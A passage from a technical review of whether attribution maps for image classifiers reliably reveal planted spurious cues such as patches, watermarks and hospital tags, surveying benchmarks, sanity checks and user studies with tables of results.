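Removing the dog lowered the first six networks' accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points but made little difference to the other four. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this pattern closely. Attributions from the other pixel-based methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog almost equally clearly for every network, so an engineer could not have used its maps to tell which networks relied on the dog.

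Zhou and colleagues object that a scene classifier need not use a pasted object, since the scene already identifies the class. The removal results only partly rule this out. The first six networks clearly used the dog for some images, but they still recognised at least 75 per cent of the bamboo forests without it. So for many images, a map that gives the dog little weight may be correct.

BAM's other two scores measure false alarms, and the plain gradient did well on them even though it scored poorly on contrast between classifiers. Grad-CAM did well on all three scores, perhaps partly because the pasted objects are large. A dog that fills a third of the scene suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid better than the small boxes in SMERF do.

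### Maps of the training images

In two more recent papers, researchers use planted patches to evaluate their own new attribution methods. Neither method produces an ordinary map of the image that the network is classifying.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, left images of cows unmarked, and adapted a pretrained network to tell the two apart. The network often labelled sheep without a square as cows. For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. The missing square had caused the error, so the corner contained nothing for the map to highlight.

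Their solution is to make maps of training images instead. For a given image, the loss has a slope with respect to each of the network's weights. If these slopes point in a similar direction for a training image and a test image, a small training step on the first also reduces the loss on the second. Bacha and George measure the similarity as

*S* = cos(∇*L*(training image), ∇*L*(test image))

where ∇*L* is the list of slopes with respect to the weights. They then compute the gradient of *S* with respect to the pixels of the training image. The resulting map shows which parts of that image affect its influence on the test prediction. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square.

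Bacha and George also varied how often the patch appeared. They trained simple networks to distinguish dogs, ships and cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and tried 17 different percentages of dogs with a coloured patch, between 0 and 100 per cent. They added the patch to pictures of ships to test whether the networks had learned the shortcut, and used dogs without patches to test whether the networks depended on it.

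Accuracy on ships with patches fell quickly as more of the training dogs had patches. The networks still recognised dogs without patches until nearly all the training dogs had them. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "dog" while still being able to recognise a dog without one. More of the maps' brightest 10 per cent of pixels also fell inside the patch as it became more common.

This trend is limited evidence that the maps become more accurate. For each percentage, Bacha and George examined only five ships and, for each ship, the ten training images that most harmed its prediction. When few dogs have a patch, fewer of those ten images may contain one, and a map cannot highlight a patch that its image lacks. Some of the increase could therefore come from the choice of images. The experiment also did not compare the new maps with standard attribution methods, so it does not show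 that the new maps locate patches better.

They did test whether the highlighted pixels mattered. In 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept the 20 per cent of the training image's pixels that were most strongly highlighted, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. The highlighted pixels therefore had more influence than random ones, although this test did not involve a planted patch.

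### Attribution to concepts

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) scores named concepts, such as "smiling", instead of individual pixels. The method finds 50 images that match the concept, locates and hides the relevant region in each, and averages the change in the classifier's predicted probability. This is in effect an automated removal test, so it does not need the network's gradients.

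Tokas and colleagues added a solid block of colour to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, at a fixed position and with a different colour for each class. As the share rose, the networks relied more on the blocks and did worse on images without them. The researchers reasoned that attribution to real concepts should shrink as this happened, and measured it for 26 concepts in portraits and 103 in everyday scenes.

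For their own method, the correlation between average attribution and the measure of reliance was 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on scenes, where 1 is perfect. For TCAV, an older concept-based method, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. However, the paper describes the test inconsistently. The text refers to four shares of marked images and a correlation with accuracy on unmarked images, while the table refers to eleven shares and the gap between accuracy on unmarked and marked images.

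More importantly for the coloured patch, the test does not measure whether the method finds the block. The block was not one of the concepts tested, so a good score shows only that attribution to those concepts declined. An engineer would see that the classifier was relying less on faces or furniture, but would still have to find out what it was using instead.

### Vision transformers

The networks in SMERF, BAM, the bird benchmark and Bacha and George's patch experiments were all convolutional. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and process them as a sequence. The results may not apply to transformers, because a network's design affects how its maps look.

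Bacha and George compared their maps for two convolutional networks and a transformer with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, using ordinary photographs without planted patches. The transformer's maps were visibly blocky, and values within a tile were often nearly uniform. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of an image would touch four tiles, which cover 1,024 pixels. If a map highlighted all four evenly, the highlighted area would contain the whole patch but have an IOU of only 400/1,024, or 0.39. The map would fail the usual threshold of 0.5, although a person could easily see where the patch was.

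Tokas and colleagues included a transformer in a separate test. They hid concepts using known outlines, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the resulting ranking of concepts with their method's ranking. On portraits, the rank correlation was 0.51 for the transformer, and 0.62 and 0.42 for two convolutional networks. TCAV scored 0.21 on the transformer. The comparison favours their method because the reference ranking also comes from hiding regions. It does not show how well a pixel map would locate a patch.

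### When to expect a hit

The best-supported condition for a map to highlight the patch is that the patch is in the image. Maps were worse at marking an absent cue in Google PAIR's essay and in Zhou and colleagues' photographs, and Grad-CAM missed an absent cue in the sheep example. The engineer should therefore look first at photographs that contain the orange square, especially photographs of cats that the classifier labels as dogs once she adds the square.

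Maps also locate the patch more reliably when it alone determines the classifier's answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from SMERF's artificial images, but the experiment is well controlled and the effect appeared in several network designs. If the square mattered only in outdoor photographs, or only together with a collar, the engineer's map would probably be less reliable.

There is less evidence on visibility and size. Larger watermarks helped SHAP but not the other methods, and no experiment varied only the compactness of the cue. A compact patch is easier for a person to recognise on the map, but one much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell or a transformer's tile will appear as a blur. The results on birds suggest that a tint or a slight change in brightness across a large area is more likely to be missed.

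Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a planted cue before relying on its maps. The engineer could copy her photographs, assign the labels at random, add a square to the photographs in one class, and train a network of the same design. If her method fails to mark the square, she has little reason to trust a dark corner on the original classifier's map. If it succeeds, she has evidence only about similar cues, because a method that finds a bold orange square could still miss a faint grey one.

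## Can a map highlight a patch that the classifier ignores?

A map can highlight a patch that the classifier ignores. Planted-cue benchmarks force a classifier to use a cue, then test whether the map misses it. To test for false alarms, an experimenter reverses this design by training a classifier that has no reason to use the patch, adding the patch to a test image, and checking whether the map highlights it.

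### One watermark, three training sets

Clark and colleagues did this in their watermark study, which used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark was a pale logo with a line of text, always at the top centre of the picture. They used three kinds of training data: the confounded 80/20 set, in which the watermark appeared mostly on dogs; the balanced set, in which it appeared evenly on both animals; and a set without watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each kind, using five random splits of the photographs and five random starting points.

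The table shows how often the networks ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confounded** | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| **Balanced** | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **No watermarks** | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The scores can be used to estimate how much the networks in the top row relied on the watermark. In the confounded test data, 64 per cent of the dog-cat pairs have the watermark on the dog only (0.8 × 0.8), 4 per cent have it on the cat only, and the rest have it on both or neither. In the balanced data, the shares are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Suppose the networks score 0.86 on pairs with two watermarks, as they do on pairs with none. The other two scores then imply that they rank the dog higher in about 98 per cent of pairs where only the dog has a watermark, but in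 only 45 per cent where only the cat has one, so the watermark was roughly as strong a cue for these networks as the animal.

The networks in the second row scored almost the same on all three kinds of test data, so the watermark had little effect on their rankings. If their maps highlight the watermark, that looks like a false alarm.

### Five hypotheses about the maps

The group used five attribution methods to map every test photograph with and without the watermark. Two were integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a similar method that averages slopes at random points between the baseline and the photograph. Two others were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which differ in how they divide the score as they pass it back to the pixels. The fifth was deconvolution, which alters the backward pass.

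For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average |*R*ᵢ| over the watermark's pixels / average |*R*ᵢ| over the whole image

where *R*ᵢ is the value the map gives to pixel *i*. An RIW of 2 means that the watermark's pixels are on average twice as bright as the picture as a whole. The watermark occupies 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to 24 per cent of the total attribution.

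Clark and colleagues set out five hypotheses about what makes the watermark bright, each with a different expected result.

| Hypothesis | What makes the watermark bright | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| **Informativeness** | Its link with the label in the training data | RIW much higher for the confounded networks |
| **Suppression** | Its use in cancelling noise | RIW much higher for the balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks |
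| **Outliers** | Its novelty | High RIW only for networks trained without watermarks |
| **Salience** | Visible properties of the test image, such as edges and brightness | High RIW on every marked photograph, however the network was trained |
| **Null** | Something else, or several of these together | No single pattern |

The first hypothesis is the one on which an engineer depends when she uses a map to look for shortcuts.

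### What the maps showed

The next table gives the average RIW for photographs of cats. The figures for marked dogs were a little lower but in the same order.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks | Same cats without the watermark, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
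| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and the highlight was brightest for the networks trained on images without watermarks. An engineer who judged by brightness alone would therefore suspect the wrong classifier.

The group also used a simple edge detector, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and involves no classifier. Its RIW was 1.79 for the marked cats and 1.07 for the unmarked ones, much like the values from the attribution methods.

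Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45 per cent (deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε), depending on the attribution method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions. They concluded that these maps depend mainly on salience and only to a minor extent on what the network has learned.

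### How strong is the case against the maps?

The percentage for the balanced networks is stronger evidence against the maps than the one for the confounded networks. A correct map of what the watermark contributes would be bright when the watermark is present and dark when it is absent, so we should expect a good method to show a strong effect of presence in the confounded networks. The problem is that the balanced networks' maps show almost the same effect.

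The figure of 2 to 3 per cent also understates the influence of training, because the calculation pools marked and unmarked photographs. For integrated gradients on these two kinds of network, presence explains 70 per cent of the variation, so training explains 2 of the remaining 30 points, or about 7 per cent. Across the five methods, this share ranges from roughly 5 to 10 per cent. The difference between the networks was always in the direction that informativeness predicts, and it was far too consistent to be chance. In the table, the confounded networks' RIW is 19 per cent higher than the balanced networks' for LRP-αβ and about 10 per cent higher for integrated gradients.

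A difference of that size is still of little use to the engineer, because she has one classifier, no balanced counterpart to compare it with, and photographs whose RIW varies for many other reasons. Weak reliance on the watermark doesn't explain the small difference, since the confounded networks used the watermark about as much as the animal. If a map had divided its attribution equally between the watermark and everything else, the RIW would have been about 4.1.

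Using absolute values is a more serious limitation. Suppose that each of 2,000 watermark pixels adds 0.001 to one network's score, while in another network, half add 0.001 and half subtract it. The watermark raises the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, yet both maps have the same RIW. Adding the signed values within the watermark would distinguish the two networks. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs to measure general importance, as many published maps do. Their result applies to maps of absolute values, and signed maps may contain more information about what the network learned.

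The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence of false alarms than the balanced networks, because the unfamiliar watermark did affect their output. Their ranking score fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on balanced data and 0.85 on confounded data. Nauta and colleagues' retrained skin-lesion classifier reacted similarly to patches it had never encountered. A feature can change a classifier's score without having been informative in training, so some of the brightness in the maps for the networks trained without watermarks may be correct. The paper does not report how far each network's score moved when the watermark appeared.

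Clark and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one network design and left each attribution method at its default settings. They controlled only the watermark, so the animals may have been as bright or brighter in some maps. They also accept that informativeness and novelty contribute something. Their five methods did not include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM best tracked a network's reliance on the pasted dog in Yang and Kim's experiment. Salience also cannot explain why the source tag was bright on only one of the two classifiers' maps of the same horse photograph.

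### Is it visual salience?

A further experiment makes "salience" a doubtful name for the cause. The watermark is paler than most of the picture, and images normally give lighter pixels higher values. Its brightness on the map could come from its edges or from its high pixel values. To separate these explanations, the group reversed the encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures look the same to a person under either encoding, and the networks classified them equally well.

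With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now received less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible change for those trained without watermarks. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still made the watermark brighter, as the edge detector did.

The zero baseline explains much of this for integrated gradients, just as it made a black patch disappear from the map. A pale pixel with a value of 0.9 under the normal code has a value of 0.1 under the reversed one, so the same average slope gives it a ninth of the attribution. The watermark stands out equally to a human eye under both codes, so visual salience cannot be driving these three methods. The size of the pixel values matters more, and the group draws much the same conclusion in discussing the reversed code.

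A second study by the group shows the same thing for a cue that covers the whole image. They converted 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles into separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting networks relied heavily on lightness, and their ranking score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the class.

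But with four of the five methods, the lightness channel's share of the attribution mainly followed the lightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network had been trained. It rose for lightened pictures and fell for darkened ones, although either change was a useful cue for the confounded networks. Deconvolution, the exception, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and did so only for the confounded networks, as a good method should. Yet it had the lowest RIW in the watermark study, so a method's performance on one kind of cue is a poor guide to its performance on another.

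### Suppressors: useful but uninformative

The balanced networks may have had a legitimate use for the watermark. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model to cancel noise in a feature that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with two inputs:

*x*₁ = *z* + *n*

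*x*₂ = *n*

Here *z* is the signal, 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and *n* is noise unrelated to the animal. For example, *x*₁ could be the brightness of a region where a watermark covers the animal's face, and *x*₂ the brightness of the watermark on the blank wall beside it. The wall doesn't help tell dogs from cats, but it shows how much the watermark has brightened the face.

If *n* is 3 for a cat, then *x*₁ is 2. If *n* is 0 for a dog, *x*₁ is only 1, so a classifier that used *x*₁ alone would rank the cat as more dog-like. The best model subtracts the noise:

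score = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*

This model classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute gradient values gives the wall as much importance as the face. For a dog with *n* = 3, gradient times input is (4, −3), and the wall accounts for 43 per cent of the total absolute attribution.

In real data the noise in the two inputs is rarely identical. Wilming and colleagues therefore derive the best weights for noise with correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂:

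*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* *s*₁ / *s*₂

The suppressor has zero weight only when the two kinds of noise are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5 and their standard deviations are equal, the suppressor has half the weight of the informative input.

Removal tests can also be misleading here. For the cat with *n* = 3, setting *x*₂ to zero changes the score from −1 to 2, so the classifier labels it a dog. Wilming and colleagues show that methods based on removing or shuffling inputs also credit the suppressor. But strengthening the watermark over both the face and the wall increases *x*₁ and *x*₂ by the same amount, so the score does not change. An engineer who inserts or removes the whole watermark would correctly find that it favours neither class, while one who erases only the part on the wall would find a large effect.

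Whether a map is wrong to highlight a suppressor depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates influence on the model's decision from statistical relation to the label. Highlighting the wall is correct in the first sense, because the classifier uses it, but wrong in the second. An engineer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether a feature is important in each sense, and the map shows at most the first. If she retrained the classifier to ignore the wall, its predictions would get worse.

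An older method, the linear pattern, addresses the second question by measuring the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, the output equals *z*, which is unrelated to *n*, so the method gives *x*₂ zero. But it would also give zero to an input that the model needs, so it cannot replace a map of what the classifier uses.

Suppression does not seem to be the main reason for Clark and colleagues' results. If it were, the watermark should have been brighter for the balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks, but it was dimmer with all five methods.

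### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

Some methods highlight a patch because they partly redraw the picture. Guided backpropagation is the best-known example. Ordinary backpropagation sends a slope back through every active ReLU, but guided backpropagation also discards the slope if it is negative. (Deconvolution, its predecessor, also discards negative slopes but ignores whether the unit was active.)

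Discarding the negative slopes can prevent opposing effects from cancelling. Suppose that two units both respond to the orange square, one with a weight of 4 for "dog" and the other with a weight of −4:

score = 4 max(0, *p*) − 4 max(0, *p*)

The square has no effect on the score, and its ordinary gradient is 4 − 4 = 0. Guided backpropagation discards the −4 and gives the square a value of 4, so its map highlights a patch that the classifier detects but does not use.

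In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show that even the ordinary gradient can trace edges in a simple convolutional network. Their network slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU to each result, and sums them. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring units whose ReLU is active. In a uniform area, all nine neighbouring units are on or off together, so every pixel has the same gradient. Along an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the gradients differ and the edge shows up in the map. This happens whatever the filter's weights are, so the map can outline a patch, which has edges on every side.

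Multiplying by the input strengthens the effect. The group multiplied an image by two sets of random numbers in place of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated both products, especially when most of the pixels were zero, as in white digits on black. Integrated gradients and some forms of LRP approximate such a product, which fits their behaviour under the reversed colour code.

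### The randomised-weights check

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a method responds to the classifier at all by comparing a trained network's maps with the maps produced after they replaced its weights with random ones. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing the network had learned remained. A map that stays the same throughout cannot show what the network learned.

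They tested a large network trained on ImageNet and several smaller ones trained on digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Guided backpropagation also did poorly in Yang and Kim's pasted-dog experiment.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the group had randomised several blocks of layers, and rankings of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the group kept the signs of the pixel values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The signs therefore depended on the trained weights much more than the outline did, which is a reason to repeat the watermark study with signed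 maps.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks classified more than 95 per cent of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Their guided backpropagation maps still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and their integrated gradients maps still showed its shape. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

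### An objection to the check

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images biases the first check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight it. For the same reason, a network with random weights also responds to the digit. The two maps may then be alike even if the method is sensitive to the network. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

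The researchers designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99 per cent accurate. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that came from a fixed list of five classes, which it did with about 77 per cent accuracy.

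Guided backpropagation passed this check. Its maps highlighted the shape for one digit network and the digit for the other. They highlighted the espresso for the trained photograph network and both halves of the picture for a random network. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer guided backpropagation on the basis of this check.

The objection shows that a failed check on single-object images is not enough to reject a method, but it does not establish that guided backpropagation is reliable. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and judged the maps from example pictures, without scoring overlap. Their tasks also favoured ignoring the irrelevant object completely, whereas the networks in Yang and Kim's experiment relied on the dog to different degrees. Guided backpropagation may distinguish clear cases but fail to reflect changes in how much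 a classifier uses a patch.

The check is also easy to pass, as Yona and Greenfeld point out, but it is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new transformer, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity only shows that the map depends on the weights. The plain gradient passes the check and can still mark a patch that has no influence on the prediction.

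### BlockMNIST: a patch where the digit could have been

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the gradient on images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained the same square pattern of lines in both classes, so it carried no information about the class. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

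The networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. When the experimenters blanked out the square pattern, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the map was highlighting places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this with a second data set in which the digit was always at the top. The pattern at the bottom was unchanged, but the gradient maps of networks trained on this data highlighted only the digit. Since the pattern's edges were the same in both data sets, this is strong evidence that the first maps highlighted the pattern because of its position.

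A gradient map can highlight such a patch because it measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the image. If a digit can appear in either block, the network has to respond to strokes in both, so a small change towards a digit shape in the block without the digit can still affect the score. The gradient correctly reflects this sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the pattern now in that block helped decide the answer. Shah and colleagues call this behaviour natural in hindsight but misleading for anyone who wants to know which parts of a given image mattered.

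They also proved a version of the result for a simplified data set and a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has *d* blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first *d*/2, chosen at random. They showed that training can lead to a classifier whose gradient has the same size in every block where the signal could have been, and is zero in the other half. With ten blocks, the one that contains the signal gets a fifth of the gradient, and the four empty blocks in the first half get the rest. A network with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in practice, although it classified every test example correctly.

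In this simplified case, gradient times input would give the right answer, because the four empty blocks contain zeros. It is less reliable with a visible patch, whose pixels are not zero. On the two-block images, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked the square pattern too.

The result for occlusion is surprising because the method works by covering parts of the image, and covering the whole pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. Covering the pattern may still have changed the scores. If so, the networks did not ignore it entirely, and some of the highlighting was correct.

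Training the networks to resist small changes designed to mislead them largely removed the problem. Their gradient maps marked the digit and left the pattern dark. The other methods also improved, except LRP on one network. The paper leaves open how this training prevents leakage.

Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in a photograph, so Shah and colleagues retrained networks on masked images from two collections of photographs. Some networks saw only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others saw only those with the smallest. When the images kept less than about 40 per cent of their pixels, the networks retrained on the largest-gradient pixels did worse than those retrained on the smallest. This suggests that leakage, or something like it, also occurs in photographs, although the test assumes that the retrained networks rely on the same features as the original.

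The position of the orange square therefore matters to the engineer. If her dogs are always in the centre of the picture, leakage is unlikely to brighten a square in the corner. If a dog's head sometimes appears in the lower left corner, the classifier has to be sensitive to that area, and the gradient map may be bright there whether or not the square affects the answer. To check this, she can make a second map of the same photograph with ordinary background in place of the square. If the corner stays equally bright, the first map was not evidence that the classifier uses the square.

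## Can maps reveal a patch that nobody suspected?

An engineer who suspects the orange square can remove it from a photograph, paste it into another, or compare maps made with and without it. If she has never noticed the square, she has to look through maps of ordinary photographs for anything that looks wrong. Whether she finds it then depends on her judgement as well as on the attribution method.

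### Snow behind the wolf

A well-known example suggests that maps can help people notice a cue they hadn't suspected. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's prediction by hiding segments of the image. They used it to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background, and the explanations helped participants notice the snow.

Snow is an easy case because everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. After noticing a cue, the viewer also has to decide that the classifier is unfit for use. Adebayo and colleagues contrast the wolf example with later studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find spurious cues using explanations.

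### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps and the people separately. They pasted every bird in the training images onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When the resulting network was shown new backgrounds with no animal in them, it labelled 97 per cent as the animal paired with them in training, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

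The group then made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask that was bright over the background and dark over the animal. They scored each match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, one that squares SmoothGrad's values and one that takes the variance of its noisy gradients, scored below 0.08.

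With a second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This mask was the first mask multiplied by the method's own map of the background without an animal, so each method was partly scored against its own output. A method that only redrew the bamboo would also have scored well. The maps did mark the background, but these scores do not show that they did so because the network relied on it.

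In the user study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps, then answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the networks.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
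|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have made participants warier of the network that relied on the background, but the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the normal network. Most participants reported that the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, so many of them noticed the problem but did not treat it as a reason to reject the network.

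Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, mostly because its predictions were wrong. A network that has learned a shortcut usually gives right answers on images like its training data, so people can't use wrong predictions to spot the problem. The researchers add that people may rely less on predictions in tasks less familiar than naming dog breeds.

### Tags, stripes and blur

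In a 2022 study, the same group asked directly whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user does not know about. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images.

They trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis, and naming dog breeds. In each task they gave one class a planted cue, either a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to separate networks that relied on a cue from normal ones. They then compared maps in three ways, again with SSIM.

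| Situation | Maps they compared | What a high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| **Known cue** | The cue-reliant network's map of an image with the cue, and a mask of the cue | The map finds the cue |
| **Unknown cue** | The cue-reliant and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue | The maps give no warning |
| **False alarm** | The normal network's map of an image with the cue, and either the cue-reliant network's map or the mask | The map blames a cue that the network ignores |

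The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched the tag's mask. In each cell, the first number is for the network that relied on the tag and the second is for the normal network.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
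| Dog breeds | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The researchers treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. In the dog task, the gradient map matched the mask more closely for the normal network than for the network that used the tag. Guided backpropagation scored highest both for finding the tag and for false alarms.

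SSIM makes both numbers hard to interpret. A mask of a small tag is dark almost everywhere, so a mostly dark map resembles the mask over most of the picture, whatever the map shows at the tag. The gap between the two numbers in a cell is therefore more informative than either number alone. It has the right sign in 11 of the 12 cells, but it is often small, and an engineer with only one network cannot calculate it.

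Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. For the blurred background, the cue-reliant networks' maps matched the mask poorly, with scores between 0.13 and 0.35, and the researchers conclude that the methods struggle with such cues. These scores may be unreliable, because an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age. But the conclusion agrees with Zhou and colleagues' bird experiments, where most maps failed to follow changes in blur or brightness.

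### Why images without the patch give no warning

As in the toy model, a missing patch contributes nothing to a photograph's score, so a map of contributions marks nothing in the corner. A network that had never learned about the patch could produce the same map.

The design of the 2022 study makes this especially likely. The tag accompanied only one of the five bone-age classes, so the network had to learn about bones to tell the other four apart. On an X-ray without a tag, it would probably rely on the bones, and its map would look reassuring.

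The measured similarities are less clear than this argument suggests. On images without the tag, the maps of the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the unknown cue. By their own scale, however, the similarity was only weak for three of the four methods, so the two networks' maps did differ.

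A difference between the maps isn't enough to signal a problem, though, because two normal networks trained from different random starts may also have different maps. We would need to measure how similar those maps are for comparison. More importantly, the engineer has no normal network to compare with hers, and a slightly different map of finger bones wouldn't make her suspect a hospital tag.

She might instead hope to come across an image that contains the cue, but her chance of doing so depends on how common the cue is. If a fifth of the images have a tag, as with the horse photographs, she has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one tagged image in ten randomly chosen maps. If one image in a hundred has the cue, her chance is only about 40 per cent with fifty maps.

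Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who wants to confirm a visible cue to use images that contain it and to explain the score of the class that the cue accompanies. A person can follow either piece of advice only if they already have a cue in mind.

### Two other kinds of explanation

The 2022 study also tested methods that do not produce maps, and they had a similar limitation. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. For the bone-age networks, the concepts were parts of the hand, such as the wrist, and the planted cues. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand, the scores for the normal and cue-reliant networks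 did not differ significantly.

Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the loss on a given test image. When the test image had the tag, the highest-ranked training images for a tag-reliant network often had it too, which could reveal the problem to someone looking for it. The ranking could falsely reassure anyone else, because a common check is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. The networks that relied on a cue did better on this check than the normal ones, presumably because all the images with the cue came from one class.

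### What 200 participants decided

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. They warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings.

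| Explanation | Normal network, unwarned | Normal network, warned | Cue-reliant network, unwarned | Cue-reliant network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

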